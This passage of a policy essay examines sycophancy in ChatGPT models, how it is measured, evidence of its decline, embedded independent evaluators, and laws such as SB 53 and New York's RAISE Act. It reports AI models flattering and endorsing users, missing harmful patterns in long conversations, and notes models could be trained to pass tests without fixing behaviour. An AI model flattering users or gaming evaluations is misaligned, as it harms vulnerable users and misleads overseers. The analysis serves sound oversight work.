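Fixed limits also have problems. Developers replace tests that have become too easy, and OpenAI warns that changes in its prompts and graders mean many scores from different system cards can't be compared. A company would have to rerun the old model on each new test and reset the limit openly. It would also need a rule for results close to the limit, since a score of 4.9% from a small sample could easily reflect a true rate of 6%. Once a score decides whether a product ships, staff also have a reason to train the model to pass the test without fixing the behavior.

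The threshold could allow exceptions. If OpenAI had promised to hold back any update that lowered HealthBench by more than two points, it could still have released the October 29 version of GPT-6 Luna by explaining why less flattery was worth a 2.2-point drop. OpenAI would have had to include a measurement of the flattery in that explanation.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy probably fell in ChatGPT between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but there is much less evidence about what has happened since. OpenAI's own figures show a large drop in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at a related task, detecting mental health problems. Its main weakness was missing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is serious because many of the worst reported cases involved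 people who talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has sections on hallucination, health, bias and jailbreaks but none on sycophancy, though the company may have counted sycophancy among the kinds of misaligned behavior it forecasts. There is no comparison for GPT-6 Luna either, so readers cannot tell whether the later models kept GPT-5's improvements on sycophancy.

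Independent research suggests that sycophancy was still common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models from several companies and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study covers models from about the same time, so it shows how common the problem was but not whether it was getting better or worse.

OpenAI's 5.2% and the 49% from Cheng and colleagues measure different things, so they do not conflict. OpenAI's figure is the share of answers that its grader considered sycophantic, while Cheng and colleagues counted how often a model endorsed what someone had done and compared that with people's responses. Suppose a user says they ignored a friend's calls for a month over a small insult, and a model calmly replies that it was healthy to protect their boundaries. That answer might pass a test for flattery because it contains no effusive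 praise, but it still tells the user that they were right. Training a model to flatter users less could therefore greatly improve its score on a flattery test but barely change how often it endorses what they have done.

To measure the trend properly, researchers would have to test every major version on the same prompts, including long conversations, and use the same grader. Outsiders can do this only while the old versions remain available. A developer can keep its own copies, so OpenAI could easily publish this comparison with each new system card.

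### What can outsiders enforce?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study the inner workings of AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

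An embedded assessor could have learned a lot in April 2025 by reading the testers' reports and the Slack channel about sycophancy. But each assessor group at OpenAI works within an agreed scope, and these groups mostly study deception, dangerous abilities and loss of control, so a personality update might fall outside their work. If a group found a problem, its main power would be to publish its findings, perhaps after the release. Publication could still influence a company that expects the findings to be reported in the news.

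California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects certain whistleblowers and makes developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A small change to a model's tone probably would not count as substantial, and the law does not require the report to cover sycophancy.

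SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A flattering chatbot could harm hundreds of people in separate conversations without meeting that definition. For the same reason, the law's protections for staff who report catastrophic dangers probably would not have covered a tester who objected to the April update.

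OpenAI might make its promise about sycophancy legally enforceable by writing a limit into its published framework. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though OpenAI could argue that the law covers only the parts about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It too targets severe harm from the most capable models, so an update like HH would probably not trigger it.

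State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked the companies to do the following, and to commit to it by January 16, 2026:

- test models for these outputs before offering them to the public
- let independent reviewers examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
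- publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs
- notify users who had been exposed to them

These requests would cover a routine personality update, and the first would have called for the test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. The letter is not a law and creates no new rules, but attorneys general already enforce consumer protection laws, which can apply to any product and to what a company says about it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite sycophancy in their case. Such a suit normally comes after the harm and may take years.

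Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards, and Engadget reports that he wants independent oversight of their training. Such an order could halt work before a release, but it might not cover an update like the one in April 2025, depending on whether the court treated a retrained version of GPT-4o as a new model.
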